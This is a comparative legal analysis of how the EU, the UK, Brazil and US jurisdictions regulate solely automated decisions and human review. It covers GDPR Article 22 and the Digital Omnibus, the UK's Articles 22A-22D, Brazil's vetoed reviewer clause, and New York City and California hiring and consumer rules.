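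The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor adopted a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. Several governments then recommended that the Council take the opinion into account.

The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) says a significant number of governments told the Council's presidency that the lack of an impact assessment made the proposal harder to examine. It reports this mainly about the definition of personal data and the cookie rules, but the lack of an assessment is a problem for Article 22 too. The Commission has offered no estimate of how many decisions would no longer need a person, and one would want that figure before calling the change a clarification.

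### What the Council did with the clause

Cyprus held the presidency in the first half of 2026 and circulated its first compromise text on 20 February. EDRi reported in March that the proposal to weaken Article 22 was "no longer present" in it.

That is correct about the article but misleading about the outcome. On 17 April the presidency explained its second compromise in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). At the request of several governments, the new text "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions" and keeps Article 22 as an individual right. According to the same note, however, recital 38 contains the Commission's clarification that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if software is not the only way to make the decision. So by April at the latest, the Council had rejected the new article but kept the Commission's interpretation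 of the old one.

Cyprus later revised the recital to also mention the right not to be subject to automated processing, Agence Europe reported in *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The draft negotiating mandate of 22 June opens recital 38 with that right. It appears to keep the rest of the recital, including the sentence that a human's ability to make the decision does not prevent automation, and the preference for the less intrusive of several automated solutions.

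Judges can use a recital to interpret an article of a law, but not to override it. Article 22 does not define "necessary", so Recital 38 would have little to override, and a lawyer defending an automated refusal would certainly cite it. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* criticises the package for placing a useful clarification about AI in a recital that will not appear in the consolidated GDPR, the version most people consult. Recital 38 would be missing from that version too, so someone who looked up Article 22 there would find the familiar wording, with no sign that the legislature had endorsed a looser reading.

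If the recital survives, the Council will have softened the requirement by interpreting the article rather than amending it. This would probably have a smaller effect than the Commission's text, because the authorities could still argue that the article requires the automation itself to be necessary, and that the recital rules out only the extreme argument about what a human could do in principle. They would have a much weaker case under the Commission's wording, which includes the word "regardless".

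The presidency does not seem to have regarded the recital as a major concession to business. When some governments doubted in June that the compromise simplified the rules enough, the presidency replied with a list of 17 measures in the GDPR and cookie rules. The measures ranged from longer deadlines for reporting data breaches to fewer cookie banners, but none concerned Article 22.

Some governments wanted to go much further than the Commission. In comments of March 2026, printed in the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), Germany proposed excluding small and medium-sized enterprises and low-risk data processing from the GDPR as far as EU and international law allow. Article 22 would not apply to a company outside the GDPR, so the meaning of "necessary" would be irrelevant to it. Germany's proposal would free far more companies from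 having to provide a human decision than the Commission's necessity clause would.

### From the Council to Parliament

Member state officials met seven times between January and June and worked through five compromise texts. The Council was due to settle its position at the end of June, but took the item off the agenda after Germany and seven other states asked for more time. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the trade association AAVIT, lists the others as the Czech Republic, Italy, Poland, Sweden, Denmark, Portugal and Austria. AAVIT welcomed the delay, as did the European industry association DIGITALEUROPE, so companies were evidently dissatisfied with the Cypriot text.

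Ireland took over the presidency in July, issued new texts in September and October, and secured agreement on 21 October 2026. Summaries of the agreed position by the Society for Computers & Law and the law firm Lewis Silkin, in its *Digital Rulebook* (2026), cover the definition of personal data, scientific research, excessive requests and breach reports. Neither lists a change to Article 22 among the GDPR amendments. This is consistent with the Council having left the article unchanged, but it is weak evidence about recital 38, because a short summary could easily omit a sentence in the preamble.

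Parliament has yet to state its view. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores members by their effect on privacy. Most of what is known about party positions comes from noyb, Max Schrems's Austrian privacy group, which opposes much of the package. According to noyb, as reported in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, centre-left members want to keep the present ones, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals.

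Negotiations between the Council and Parliament can begin only once Parliament has agreed its position, which it had not done by late October. In March the heads of government called for a deal on all pending simplification packages before the end of 2026, but a deal on this one by then now looks very unlikely. The Commission's version of Article 22 formally remains an option in those negotiations. Until the negotiations produce a law, a bank that wants to automate its refusals has to satisfy the current article.

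## The United Kingdom's replacement of Article 22

The UK has already replaced its Article 22, while the EU institutions are still negotiating over theirs. After leaving the EU, the UK kept the GDPR, including Article 22, as domestic law under the name UK GDPR. On 5 February 2026, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. These lift the general ban but add the word "meaningful" to the statute.

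### From deletion to replacement

In June 2021, a taskforce of three Conservative MPs recommended deleting Article 22. The prime minister had asked them for ideas on regulation after Brexit, and they argued that human review made it costly and impractical to automate routine work. The government consulted the public on the proposal that September in *Data: a new direction*. The Information Commissioner objected that losing the right to human review would reduce trust in AI, and most respondents on this point opposed deletion. In June 2022 the government dropped the proposal and promised to rewrite the article as a right to safeguards.

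The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill of July 2022 followed that plan. Ministers replaced it with a second version in March 2023, which lapsed when the prime minister called the 2024 general election. Labour won and introduced a new Bill in October 2024 with largely the same clauses on automated decisions. Members of the House of Lords proposed amendments to define meaningful involvement, for example by requiring a reviewer with the competence and authority to change the decision. The Act lists no such criteria because the government preferred to leave them to regulations and guidance, and it promised a statutory code of practice.

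Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* says the government considered the old rules too complex and wanted to encourage innovation and efficiency while keeping strong protection against unfairness and discrimination. Chambers' *What did the UK mean by smart data use* is more sceptical of the need for reform. It says businesses had lobbied on automated decisions for some time, often without appreciating that these were not illegal and only required human oversight in some circumstances. This slightly understates the old law's restrictions, because a company without an exception had to put a person into the process. But a company with an exception could already automate, and some of the demand for reform may have come from companies that did not know this.

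### Article 22A: the definition

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The old article did not define "solely", and British guidance on the word was inconsistent. *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, a short guide from the regulator (the ICO), said a solely automated decision must have "no human involvement". Read literally, this would have let a company avoid the ban by having a person sign off on the decision. But in April 2019 the ICO had already insisted that reviewers be active and have the "authority and competence" to go against the system's recommendation.

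Parliament enacted the stricter of these two accounts. The ICO calls this a clarification of its existing position, which seems fair, although that position now binds courts, which could have rejected it when it was only guidance.

The ICO's draft guidance in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) explains that the test also refers to profiling because profiling is often so complex that a reviewer struggles to explain or challenge the outcome. An employee can check in a minute whether an applicant's stated salary matches a payslip. But if the software gives the applicant a risk score of 38, the employee needs to know a good deal about the model before disagreeing with the score.

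### Article 22B: the bans that remain

Article 22B keeps the ban for sensitive data, which the GDPR calls special category data, even if a decision rests only partly on such data. The ban has two exceptions. The first applies if the person gives explicit consent, but the decision must then be based entirely on data that the consent covers. On this wording, an insurer with consent to use medical records could not add a lifestyle score from another company without consent for that too. The second applies if the decision is necessary for a contract or is required or authorised by law, but in either case the use of the data must also serve a substantial public interest.

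The ban's scope depends on what counts as sensitive data. The ICO took a broad view in a November 2026 report on online advertising. According to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*, the regulator thinks an inferred health condition can be special category data even if the inference is uncertain. If the same reasoning applies to lending, the ban still covers a bank whose software infers illness from pharmacy payments and refuses a loan for that reason.

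A second ban, in Article 22B, covers solely automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interest". This is a legal ground in the UK GDPR for using data for listed purposes, approved in advance as being in the public interest. An organisation that relies on it does not have to weigh its purpose against the effect on the person, but the ban means it must still involve a human in the decision.

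### Article 22C: the safeguards

Article 22C requires four safeguards for the solely automated decisions that Article 22B permits: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention on request and a way to contest the outcome. The old article listed all but the first, and only for decisions based on a contract or consent. The explicit duty to inform the person affected about each decision is therefore an improvement for them, at least on paper.

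The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another part of the draft guidance, sets out what the duty involves. A general privacy notice does not satisfy it. Someone refused a loan might need to know which risk factors the software identified, what data it used and what period the data covered. A person who challenges the decision should get an answer within a month, or within three if the case is complex.

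The draft distinguishes human *involvement*, which comes before the decision and can exempt it from the rules, from human *intervention*, which comes afterwards at the request of the person affected. The standard for the reviewer is similar in both cases. A reviewer who intervenes needs the training, authority and information to change the outcome, and must consider any new evidence the person sends. The ICO also wants organisations to track the results, because regular reversals may mean the software is faulty.

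### Which decisions change status

The new articles affect the following solely automated decisions differently, assuming each decision is significant and the organisation has some lawful basis for using the data.

| Decision | Before 5 February 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A bank refuses a loan because of the applicant's income and payment history | Forbidden unless necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent | Allowed with the four safeguards |
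| An employer with 60 applicants rejects the low scorers | Probably forbidden, since a recruiter could read 60 applications | Allowed with the four safeguards |
| An insurer refuses cover because of medical records | Forbidden without explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest | Still forbidden unless one of the conditions in Article 22B applies |

The first two rows depend mostly on the ordinary "legitimate interests" ground. It lets an organisation use personal data for its own purposes if the person's interests do not override them. The EU's article does not include this ground among its exceptions for solely automated decisions, but in Britain an organisation can now rely on it to make one.

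In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically suspending drivers with low customer ratings or suspected fraud, and for deactivating accounts when ratings stayed low. The fine was almost 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and Uber has appealed. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), Uber could rely on legitimate interests for the same process in Britain, but it would still have to tell drivers about the decisions and let them request a human review. A company in Uber's position would therefore need a working appeals process in Britain, and in the EU it would also need one of the three exceptions.

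The new rules are not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox notes, so a British driver fired by software in January 2026 can still rely on the old Article 22.

### Article 22D: what ministers can change

Ministers can adjust the rules by regulation if both Houses of Parliament approve. They have had these powers since the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, more than seven months before the new rules on automated decisions took effect.

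Ministers can use their powers over the safeguards only to strengthen them. They may add safeguards, specify how organisations must provide them, or declare that a particular measure is not good enough, but they may not amend Article 22C itself. Their powers over what counts as meaningful involvement or a similarly significant effect have no such limit, so they can narrow either definition as well as widen it.

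Ministers could therefore leave all four safeguards intact and still reduce the number of people who have them. If they made a regulation under which a manager's approval of a ranked list always counted as meaningful involvement, rejected applicants would lose the right to an explanation and a review, because their rejections would no longer count as solely automated. The ban on using sensitive data would also stop applying to those rejections. Ministers could instead provide that such approval never counts, which would extend the safeguards to applicants in cases where employers now claim that a human makes the decision.

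### What the regulator counts as meaningful

The ICO's guidance in 2025 was still the older text, with a notice on ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* that it was under review because of the Act. The draft of 31 March 2026 is much more specific. For involvement to be meaningful, a person should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
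- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The person should do this for every decision. The ICO says that checking a sample is not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count either. The ICO gives a modest example of what does count: a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and the HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

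Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes that the draft puts more emphasis than before on the reviewer's capacity. This could be demanding, because few hiring managers understand the logic of the software that scores their applicants. A strict regulator could treat many decisions as solely automated even though someone reviewed them conscientiously.

The draft may narrow the rules in another respect. The ICO does not regard software as making a decision if it only applies a simple rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A lender could argue that a rule to refuse everyone who earns less than £20,000 is just as simple. The refusal would then not be an automated decision, and the applicant would have none of the safeguards. The draft does not quite support this argument, since it also lists calculating tax as a decision with legal effect, and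 tax software mostly applies rules that people set beforehand. The final guidance will need to make clearer when applying a preset rule counts as a decision.

The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May. Mondaq's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice* said the final version was due that summer, but on 13 November ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming", so the March text was probably still a draft. Since 12 May 2026 the regulator has also had a duty to write the statutory code, which Mondaq expects to take effect in 2027 at the earliest. Courts will have to take the code into account where it is relevant, so it may do more than the guidance to settle what "meaningful" requires.

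### Employers who thought they were deciding

Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO applied its view of meaningful involvement to recruitment in a study that drew on conversations with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed their software only supported human decisions, and they required hiring managers to look at the scores and select candidates by hand.

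ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the resulting report, says that managers often concentrated on the candidates with high scores instead and were unlikely to read the answers of those with low ones. In the ICO's case study, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review all of them, but only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked on each one. A single recruitment process can therefore include both human and solely automated decisions, depending on the candidate.

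The thirty employers in the ICO's study are too few to establish how common this is, but they had little reason to make their own reviews look worse than they were. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely, but the survey comes from Zinc, which sells background checks.

Suppose an employer has 500 applicants and its software marks 400 of them red. Under the old article, admitting that nobody had considered those 400 was probably admitting a breach, so the employer had a reason to insist that the manager's click was a human decision. Under the new articles, it can admit that the decisions were automated and apply the safeguards. At ten minutes per application, considering all 400 properly would take about 67 hours. If one in ten of the rejected candidates asked for a review, the reviews would take less than seven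 hours, though the employer would also have to explain its decision to all 400.

The ICO leaves employers free to choose between these options. Candidates could fare better than the study found, because someone who now gets a standard rejection would at least learn that software was responsible and could ask for a person. But 360 of the 400 lose the human decision that the old law required on paper. On balance the Act softens the requirement, because the stricter definition mostly confirms what the regulator already thought, while lifting the ban makes a large class of decisions lawful.

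The replacement also depends on people using their new rights, which some may be unable to do. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) lists among the risks that children, people with precarious finances and people with certain disabilities may be less able to understand or challenge a decision. The same chapter lists the benefits of wider automation as faster and more consistent decisions and a cheaper way for small firms to grow.

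### Decisions that software shapes but a person takes

Some critics think the debate is too narrow. EPIC, an American privacy group, told the ICO that its guidance deals with "an extremely narrow area" of automated decision-making, because the guidance applies only if the effect is serious and no human is meaningfully involved. If a trained official considers a case properly but follows the software's recommendation, the person affected has no rights under Article 22C, however much the software influenced the official.

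Older law may fill part of this gap for decisions by public authorities. In a dispute over grammar schools in Tameside, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a minister must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed for a decision. Huq (2026) argues from this ruling in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case.

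This duty would cover decisions that Article 22C does not, but it is a weak control. The authority has considerable freedom to decide what to investigate, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with its inquiries. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law whom Huq discusses, doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Neither standard would help an applicant rejected by a private bank or employer, because the duty applies only to public authorities.

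### The European Commission's review

Companies can send personal data from the EU to Britain without special contracts because the European Commission has adopted an adequacy decision, a finding that British law protects the data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. According to Mondaq's *UK data protection and privacy reform goes live*, the Commission scrutinised the changes to automated decision-making and international transfers in particular when it reviewed that decision, and concern about keeping the decision ultimately stopped the government from overhauling data protection as radically as it had once planned.

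The Commission renewed its adequacy decision in December 2025, until December 2031. It accepted that British law as a whole was still essentially equivalent to EU law, but this does not mean that Articles 22A to 22D give the same protection as Article 22. The Commission had also proposed relaxing the EU's own article a month earlier, which would have made it awkward to object strongly to the British change. The European Data Protection Board had been more concerned about future changes, and asked the Commission to monitor how ministers use their new powers to change the rules by regulation. If ministers declared a routine click to be meaningful involvement, the Commission could suspend or withdraw the decision before 2031.

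## Brazil's removal of review by a natural person

Britain gave up its general ban on solely automated decisions but kept human review for anyone who asks. Brazil had no such ban, but its data protection law of August 2018 (the LGPD) gave people a right to have solely automated decisions reviewed "by a natural person" (*por pessoa natural*), meaning a human being rather than a company. An outgoing president deleted that phrase four months later. Congress put back a weaker version, but the next president vetoed it, and the veto survived in the Senate by one vote.

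### The successive wordings

The Brazilian government's consolidated copy of the law, Planalto's *Lei 13.709/2018* (2018), prints the versions of Article 20 one below the other.

| Stage | What Article 20 grants | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original law, August 2018 | A right to request "review, by a natural person" | A human |
| Provisional Measure 869, December 2018 | A right to request "the review" | Not specified |
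| Bill passed by Congress, May 2019 | The same, plus a paragraph 3: the review "must be carried out by a natural person" | A human, under rules adjusted to the organisation |
| Law 13.853, July 2019, after the veto | A right to request "the review" | Not specified |

The rest of the sentence hardly changed. It covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a word taken from the European model, so Brazilian lawyers can also argue about whether token human involvement takes a decision outside the rule. In other respects the article is broader than its model. A decision need only affect a person's interests, and the effect need not be legal or similarly significant. The article also expressly includes decisions that define someone's credit profile, so a Brazilian credit agency would find it hard to argue, as SCHUFA did, that it merely supplies a score and decides nothing.

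### The provisional measure

President Michel Temer signed *Medida Provisória nº 869, de 27 de dezembro de 2018* (Presidência da República, 2018) in the last week of his term. A provisional measure has the force of law immediately, and Congress votes on it afterwards. The constitution reserves such measures for relevant and urgent matters.

The measure was urgent because the country had a data protection law but no authority to enforce it, according to the explanatory memorandum published by Achados e Pedidos (2019), an archive of Brazilian freedom of information requests. Temer had vetoed the chapter creating an authority because Congress had no power to initiate it. The new body had to be running before the law took effect, which was a good reason to hurry, but this has no bearing on who should review a refused loan.

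The measure changed the substance of the opening of Article 20. The original sentence clearly required a natural person to carry out the review, but the new one doesn't specify who must do it. The measure also tidied the grammar slightly, and a summary by the Senado Federal, the upper house, describes the change as the correction of a drafting flaw.

Brazil's law on credit registers already used the shorter wording. As quoted in slides in the Federal Senate's files, it lets consumers request the review of a decision made exclusively by automated means, without specifying who must review it. The same slides present Article 20 as a broader guarantee of due process against mistaken automated decisions, and list review by a natural person among its elements. Deleting the reference to a natural person reduced the general law's protection to roughly that of the credit law.

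The LGPD was not due to apply until February 2020, 18 months after its publication. Temer removed the right to a human review before anyone in Brazil had been able to use it.

### What Congress put back

Both houses passed an amended version of the measure in May 2019, according to the regional news site Informe Manaus. They kept Temer's opening sentence and restored the human reviewer in a separate paragraph. The new data protection authority was to write the detailed rules, taking into account the nature and size of the organisation or the volume of data it processed.

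This was already softer than the 2018 law, which made no distinction between large and small firms. It is unclear how much softer, because the paragraph says that a person "must" carry out the review but leaves the conditions to regulation. The authority might have been able to exempt small firms, or only to give them longer deadlines and simpler procedures.

President Jair Bolsonaro signed the bill in July but vetoed nine of its provisions, including this paragraph. Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019) says that the ministries of the economy and of science and technology, the federal comptroller's office and the central bank had asked for the veto of this paragraph. Its main reasons were that allowing human review of every solely automated decision would make the business plans of many companies, "notably startups", unworkable, and that it would interfere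 with how banks assess credit risk. The message says this interference would reduce the supply of credit and affect its price, with consequences for inflation and monetary policy.

The veto message gives no figures for these claims. It also omits that the vetoed paragraph required the authority to consider an organisation's size, which was how Congress addressed the worry about startups. The claim about inflation seems especially far-fetched, because a review takes place only if somebody asks for one, and the reviewer can still confirm the refusal. According to a reply in Achados e Pedidos (2019), a request for the ministries' technical and legal opinions was at first refused on the ground of lawyers' professional secrecy, so it was not possible at that point to check whether the government had estimated the cost.

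### One vote short in the Senate

Civil-society groups campaigned against the vetoes. Congresso em Foco's *Propostas sobre proteção de dados pessoais são debatidas no Congresso* reports that a coalition including the media-rights group Intervozes said the vetoes disregarded two years of negotiation among legislators, business and civil society. The coalition asked Congress to reverse at least three of them, including the veto of review by a natural person. The consumer institute Idec also called for that veto to be reversed in *Legislativo precisa defender os consumidores*.

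Overturning a veto takes at least 257 deputies and 41 senators, as Serpro's *Congresso aprecia vetos presidenciais à Lei nº 13.853/2019* explains. These are absolute majorities, so a member who stays away in effect helps the president. Congress dealt with the other eight vetoes on 24 September 2019 and overturned five. It voted on human review on 2 October:

| Chamber | To keep the veto | To overturn it | Needed to overturn |
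|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Deputies | 163 | 261 | 257 |
| Senate | 15 | 40 | 41 |

The official transcript, Congresso Nacional's *18ª Sessão Conjunta* (2019), shows how much depended on attendance. The senators had spent the day on pension reform, and many had gone back to their offices by the time the deputies finished voting, so Davi Alcolumbre, who was presiding, had his staff telephone the party leaders. Meanwhile, the leader of the MDB, a large centrist party, first told his senators to keep the veto and then changed his recommendation, saying that citizens needed a human being responsible for their complaint. The Democrats also dropped their support for the veto and let their senators vote as they liked.

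Senator Rodrigo Cunha, who wanted the veto overturned, asked for more time for colleagues to arrive. Alcolumbre agreed to wait another ten minutes and eventually closed the vote. He had earlier put attendance at 70, so about 15 of the senators supposedly present voted neither way.

Across the two chambers, 301 members voted to restore the human reviewer and 178 voted against. The result was legally valid, but it does not suggest that Congress had changed its mind.

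### Would human review have burdened small firms?

In the debate, the veto's supporters spoke mostly about startups. Vinicius Poit, a deputy from the pro-market party Novo, described two friends who write a program that soon reaches 1,000 people, or 100,000. He asked how they could review every error by hand, and added that humans cannot review some algorithms at all. Joice Hasselmann, speaking for the government, said that forcing companies to hire reviewers would keep startups out of Brazil. JHC, another deputy, accepted that large companies could meet the requirement but thought it would be impossible for 90% of the market.

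Suppose one person in a hundred asks for a review, and each review takes ten minutes. A firm that makes 1,000 automated decisions a month would have ten reviews to do, which would take less than two hours. A firm that makes 100,000 would have 1,000 reviews and need about 167 hours, or roughly one full-time employee. That is a real cost, but few firms that make 100,000 decisions a month have only two people.

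The estimate depends on how many people ask for review, and the breadth of Article 20 gave critics of human review a better argument than the one they used. The article covers any decision that affects a person's interests, including consumer profiles, so a shop might have to have a person review why it offered someone the wrong discount. Congress could have limited human review to serious decisions, but the veto removed it for serious and trivial decisions.

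Celso Russomanno, a deputy known for his work on consumer rights, replied that colleagues had misunderstood the proposal. He said nobody would have to review a whole database. A customer would point out a mistyped entry, and the startup's owner could correct it without hiring anyone. This described the right too narrowly. Article 18 of the LGPD already lets people have inaccurate data corrected, and the veto did not change that article. Review under Article 20 concerns the decision, which can be wrong even if all the data are right.

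That difference is also the main objection to review by machine. If a lender's software refuses a woman because its records show a debt she has in fact paid, running it again on corrected records may well produce the right answer. But if the records are accurate and the software counts against her six months of reduced income during maternity leave, running it again will produce the same refusal. A second program built to catch such cases might help, if somebody foresaw them and gave it the relevant information. A human reviewer can at least read a letter from her explaining the leave, though they may not act on it.

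Others in the debate cared more about responsibility than accuracy. Russomanno said that nobody can hold a computer liable, in civil or criminal law, for a correction. Orlando Silva, a deputy from the Communist Party of Brazil, argued that people write the algorithms and make mistakes in them, so anyone harmed should be able to reach a person. He responded to the objection about cost by telling members that the authority would treat small companies and startups differently.

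Poit's remark about algorithms that no human can review is the hardest to answer, but it supports the veto less than he supposed. If nobody at a company can work out why its software refused a customer, the company will also struggle to give the explanation that the law still requires.

### What remains of Article 20

People can still request a review, but the law no longer says what counts as one. In *Congresso aprecia veto ao artigo 20 da LGPD*, Serpro, the federal government's IT company, took the veto to mean that another machine could do the review. The law neither confirms nor rules out this reading. A claimant could argue that rerunning the same program only repeats the decision and doesn't review it. It would be harder to persuade a court that the law always requires a human, because the legislature wrote that requirement and the president vetoed it.

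Suppose 95 of the invented bank's refused applicants ask for a review. British law requires the bank to have a person look at every case, while Brazilian law requires it to review every case, but possibly without a person looking at any of them.

The duty to inform did not change. On request, an organisation must give "clear and adequate" information about the criteria and procedures behind the automated decision, subject to trade and industrial secrets. If it withholds the information as secret, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination, but it need not, and the paragraph mentions only discriminatory aspects. An applicant refused for a foolish but non-discriminatory reason may therefore get neither an explanation nor an audit if the formula is secret. The applicant can still petition the authority, complain to a consumer protection body or sue. Suing can lead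 to review by a human judge, but it is slow and expensive.

### The courts, the authority and later bills

Courts have applied the shortened article to work as well as credit. In June 2024 a panel of the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for most questions of federal law, considered the case of a driver removed from a ride-hailing platform. It treated the information behind the removal as personal data and held that drivers can demand a review of automated decisions that define their professional profile. The platform may suspend a driver immediately for serious conduct, provided the driver can present a defence afterwards. The chance to present a defence makes the review more than a formality, but does not guarantee that a person will conduct it.

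The data protection authority did not ask for public comments on automated decisions until November 2024, four years after the LGPD took effect, leaving courts and scholars to interpret Article 20 in the meantime.

Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 4496, de 2019* (2019), which Senator Styvenson Valentim introduced between the veto and the vote on it, would define "automated decision" in the law. A definition could settle whether a routine click is enough to take a decision outside Article 20, but it would not by itself restore human review.

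The broader bill on artificial intelligence, PL 2338/2023, goes further. The version that the Senate passed in December 2024 gives people affected by high-risk AI systems a right to human review, taking into account the context, the risk and the state of the technology. It would restore a human reviewer for a narrower class of decisions than the LGPD covered in 2018, and the reference to the state of the technology might let companies revive Poit's argument that humans cannot review some systems. The bill then went to a special committee in the Chamber of Deputies, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. In October 2019, he had urged members to overturn the veto, saying they were only being asked to guarantee a human being at the other end of a complaint.

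## American rules on hiring tools, consumer decisions and federal agencies

The United States has no general counterpart to Brazil's Article 20 or the EU's Article 22. Cities, states and the White House have written separate rules for software that makes or shapes decisions, and each rule applies only if the software has enough influence on the outcome. The definition of that influence largely determines how many people a rule protects. Regulators in New York and California settled on narrow definitions before their rules took effect. The White House cut back its rules for federal agencies four months after they began to apply.

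### "Substantially assist or replace" in New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* regulates software that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for racial and gender bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results and notified candidates in the city. The notice must tell candidates how to request an alternative selection process. This is the closest the law comes to requiring a human decision, but the city's implementing rules do not require the employer to provide an alternative.

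The law covers a tool if the employer uses its score, classification or recommendation to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In ordinary English, a recruiter who reads 50 applications with a software score at the top of each is probably getting substantial assistance. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, published two drafts of its rules and held two public hearings before it adopted a final version in April 2023. According to Perkins Coie, a law firm, the final rules count only three practices as substantially assisting or replacing discretion:

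- relying on the tool's output alone, with no other factors considered
- giving the output more weight than any other single criterion
- using the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a human decision

Suppose an employer bases its hiring decisions 30% on a software score, 25% on an interview, 25% on work experience and 20% on a written test. The law covers the software because its score has more weight than any other criterion. If a second employer gives the score 45% and an interview 55%, the law doesn't cover the software, even though the score has more influence than it does at the first employer.

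Most recruiters don't weigh each factor by a fixed percentage. If a hiring manager looks at a score, reads a CV and forms an impression, it is hard to establish which of the three counted most, and the employer is the first to judge whether the law applies.

The three-part definition appears to soften the law through interpretation, because it leaves out tools that a plain reading of "substantially assist" would include. But Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* (2023) notes that the final rules defined a covered tool more broadly than the December 2022 draft did. The trade publication CIO Dive reports that the department attributed changes in the final version to comments it received around the second hearing.

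### What researchers and auditors found

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators take the position of a job applicant and look for the documents the law required from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than one in twenty, and notices to candidates from 13.

These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that their software did not "substantially assist" them. An outsider cannot tell these employers from one that ignored the law. The researchers called this situation "null compliance". *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of discrimination by hiring software, cites their work as evidence that the law has had limited effect because employers decide whether it applies to them.

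In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144. The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found 17 potential cases among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

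According to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Job applicants were often unaware that software had screened them. This makes a complaint-based system unreliable, because an employer that wrongly decides the law does not apply to it will not send the notice that might prompt a complaint.

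The audit is better evidence of poor enforcement than of a bad definition. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the 13 recommendations. More active inspectors would presumably catch employers that rely on a score alone and publish nothing, but they would find it much harder to refute an employer who says that the interview mattered slightly more than the score.

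An applicant may learn little even from a published audit about how a tool treats candidates for a particular job. Auditors compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* points out that the city's own worked example appears to merge data from several employers and positions. A tool that favours men for one job and women for another could look balanced in the merged figures.

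### The successive drafts in California

California's rules come closer to requiring a human decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which implements the state's consumer privacy law, wrote them for businesses that use "automated decisionmaking technology" for significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing and jobs. These businesses must notify people before using the technology, explain on request how they used it, and generally let people opt out. In some cases, a business need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision.

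The agency changed its definition of the technology several times. Syrenis, a privacy software company, reproduces an early and a later draft, and Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology* describes the draft between them.

| Version | What the technology must do to a decision |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Make or execute it, in whole or part, or "facilitate human decisionmaking" |
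| November 2024 | Execute it, or replace or "substantially facilitate" human decision-making |
| Spring 2025 | Execute it, or replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making |
| Final, July 2025 | Replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making |

Under the November 2024 draft, software substantially facilitated a decision if a person used its output as a key factor, for instance by treating a score as a primary reason to refuse an application. The decisive change came in spring 2025, and under the final version software substantially replaces human decision-making only if the business uses its output "without human involvement".

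Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes the final test of human involvement. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

This is a demanding test, similar to the British regulator's account of meaningful involvement. Suppose a loan officer refuses a loan mainly because of a low software score, but understands the score, reads the rest of the file and could have approved the loan. The November 2024 draft covered this refusal, but the final rules do not, so they give the applicant no right to a notice, an explanation or an opt-out. The EU's Court of Justice moved in the opposite direction in its SCHUFA judgment on credit scores.

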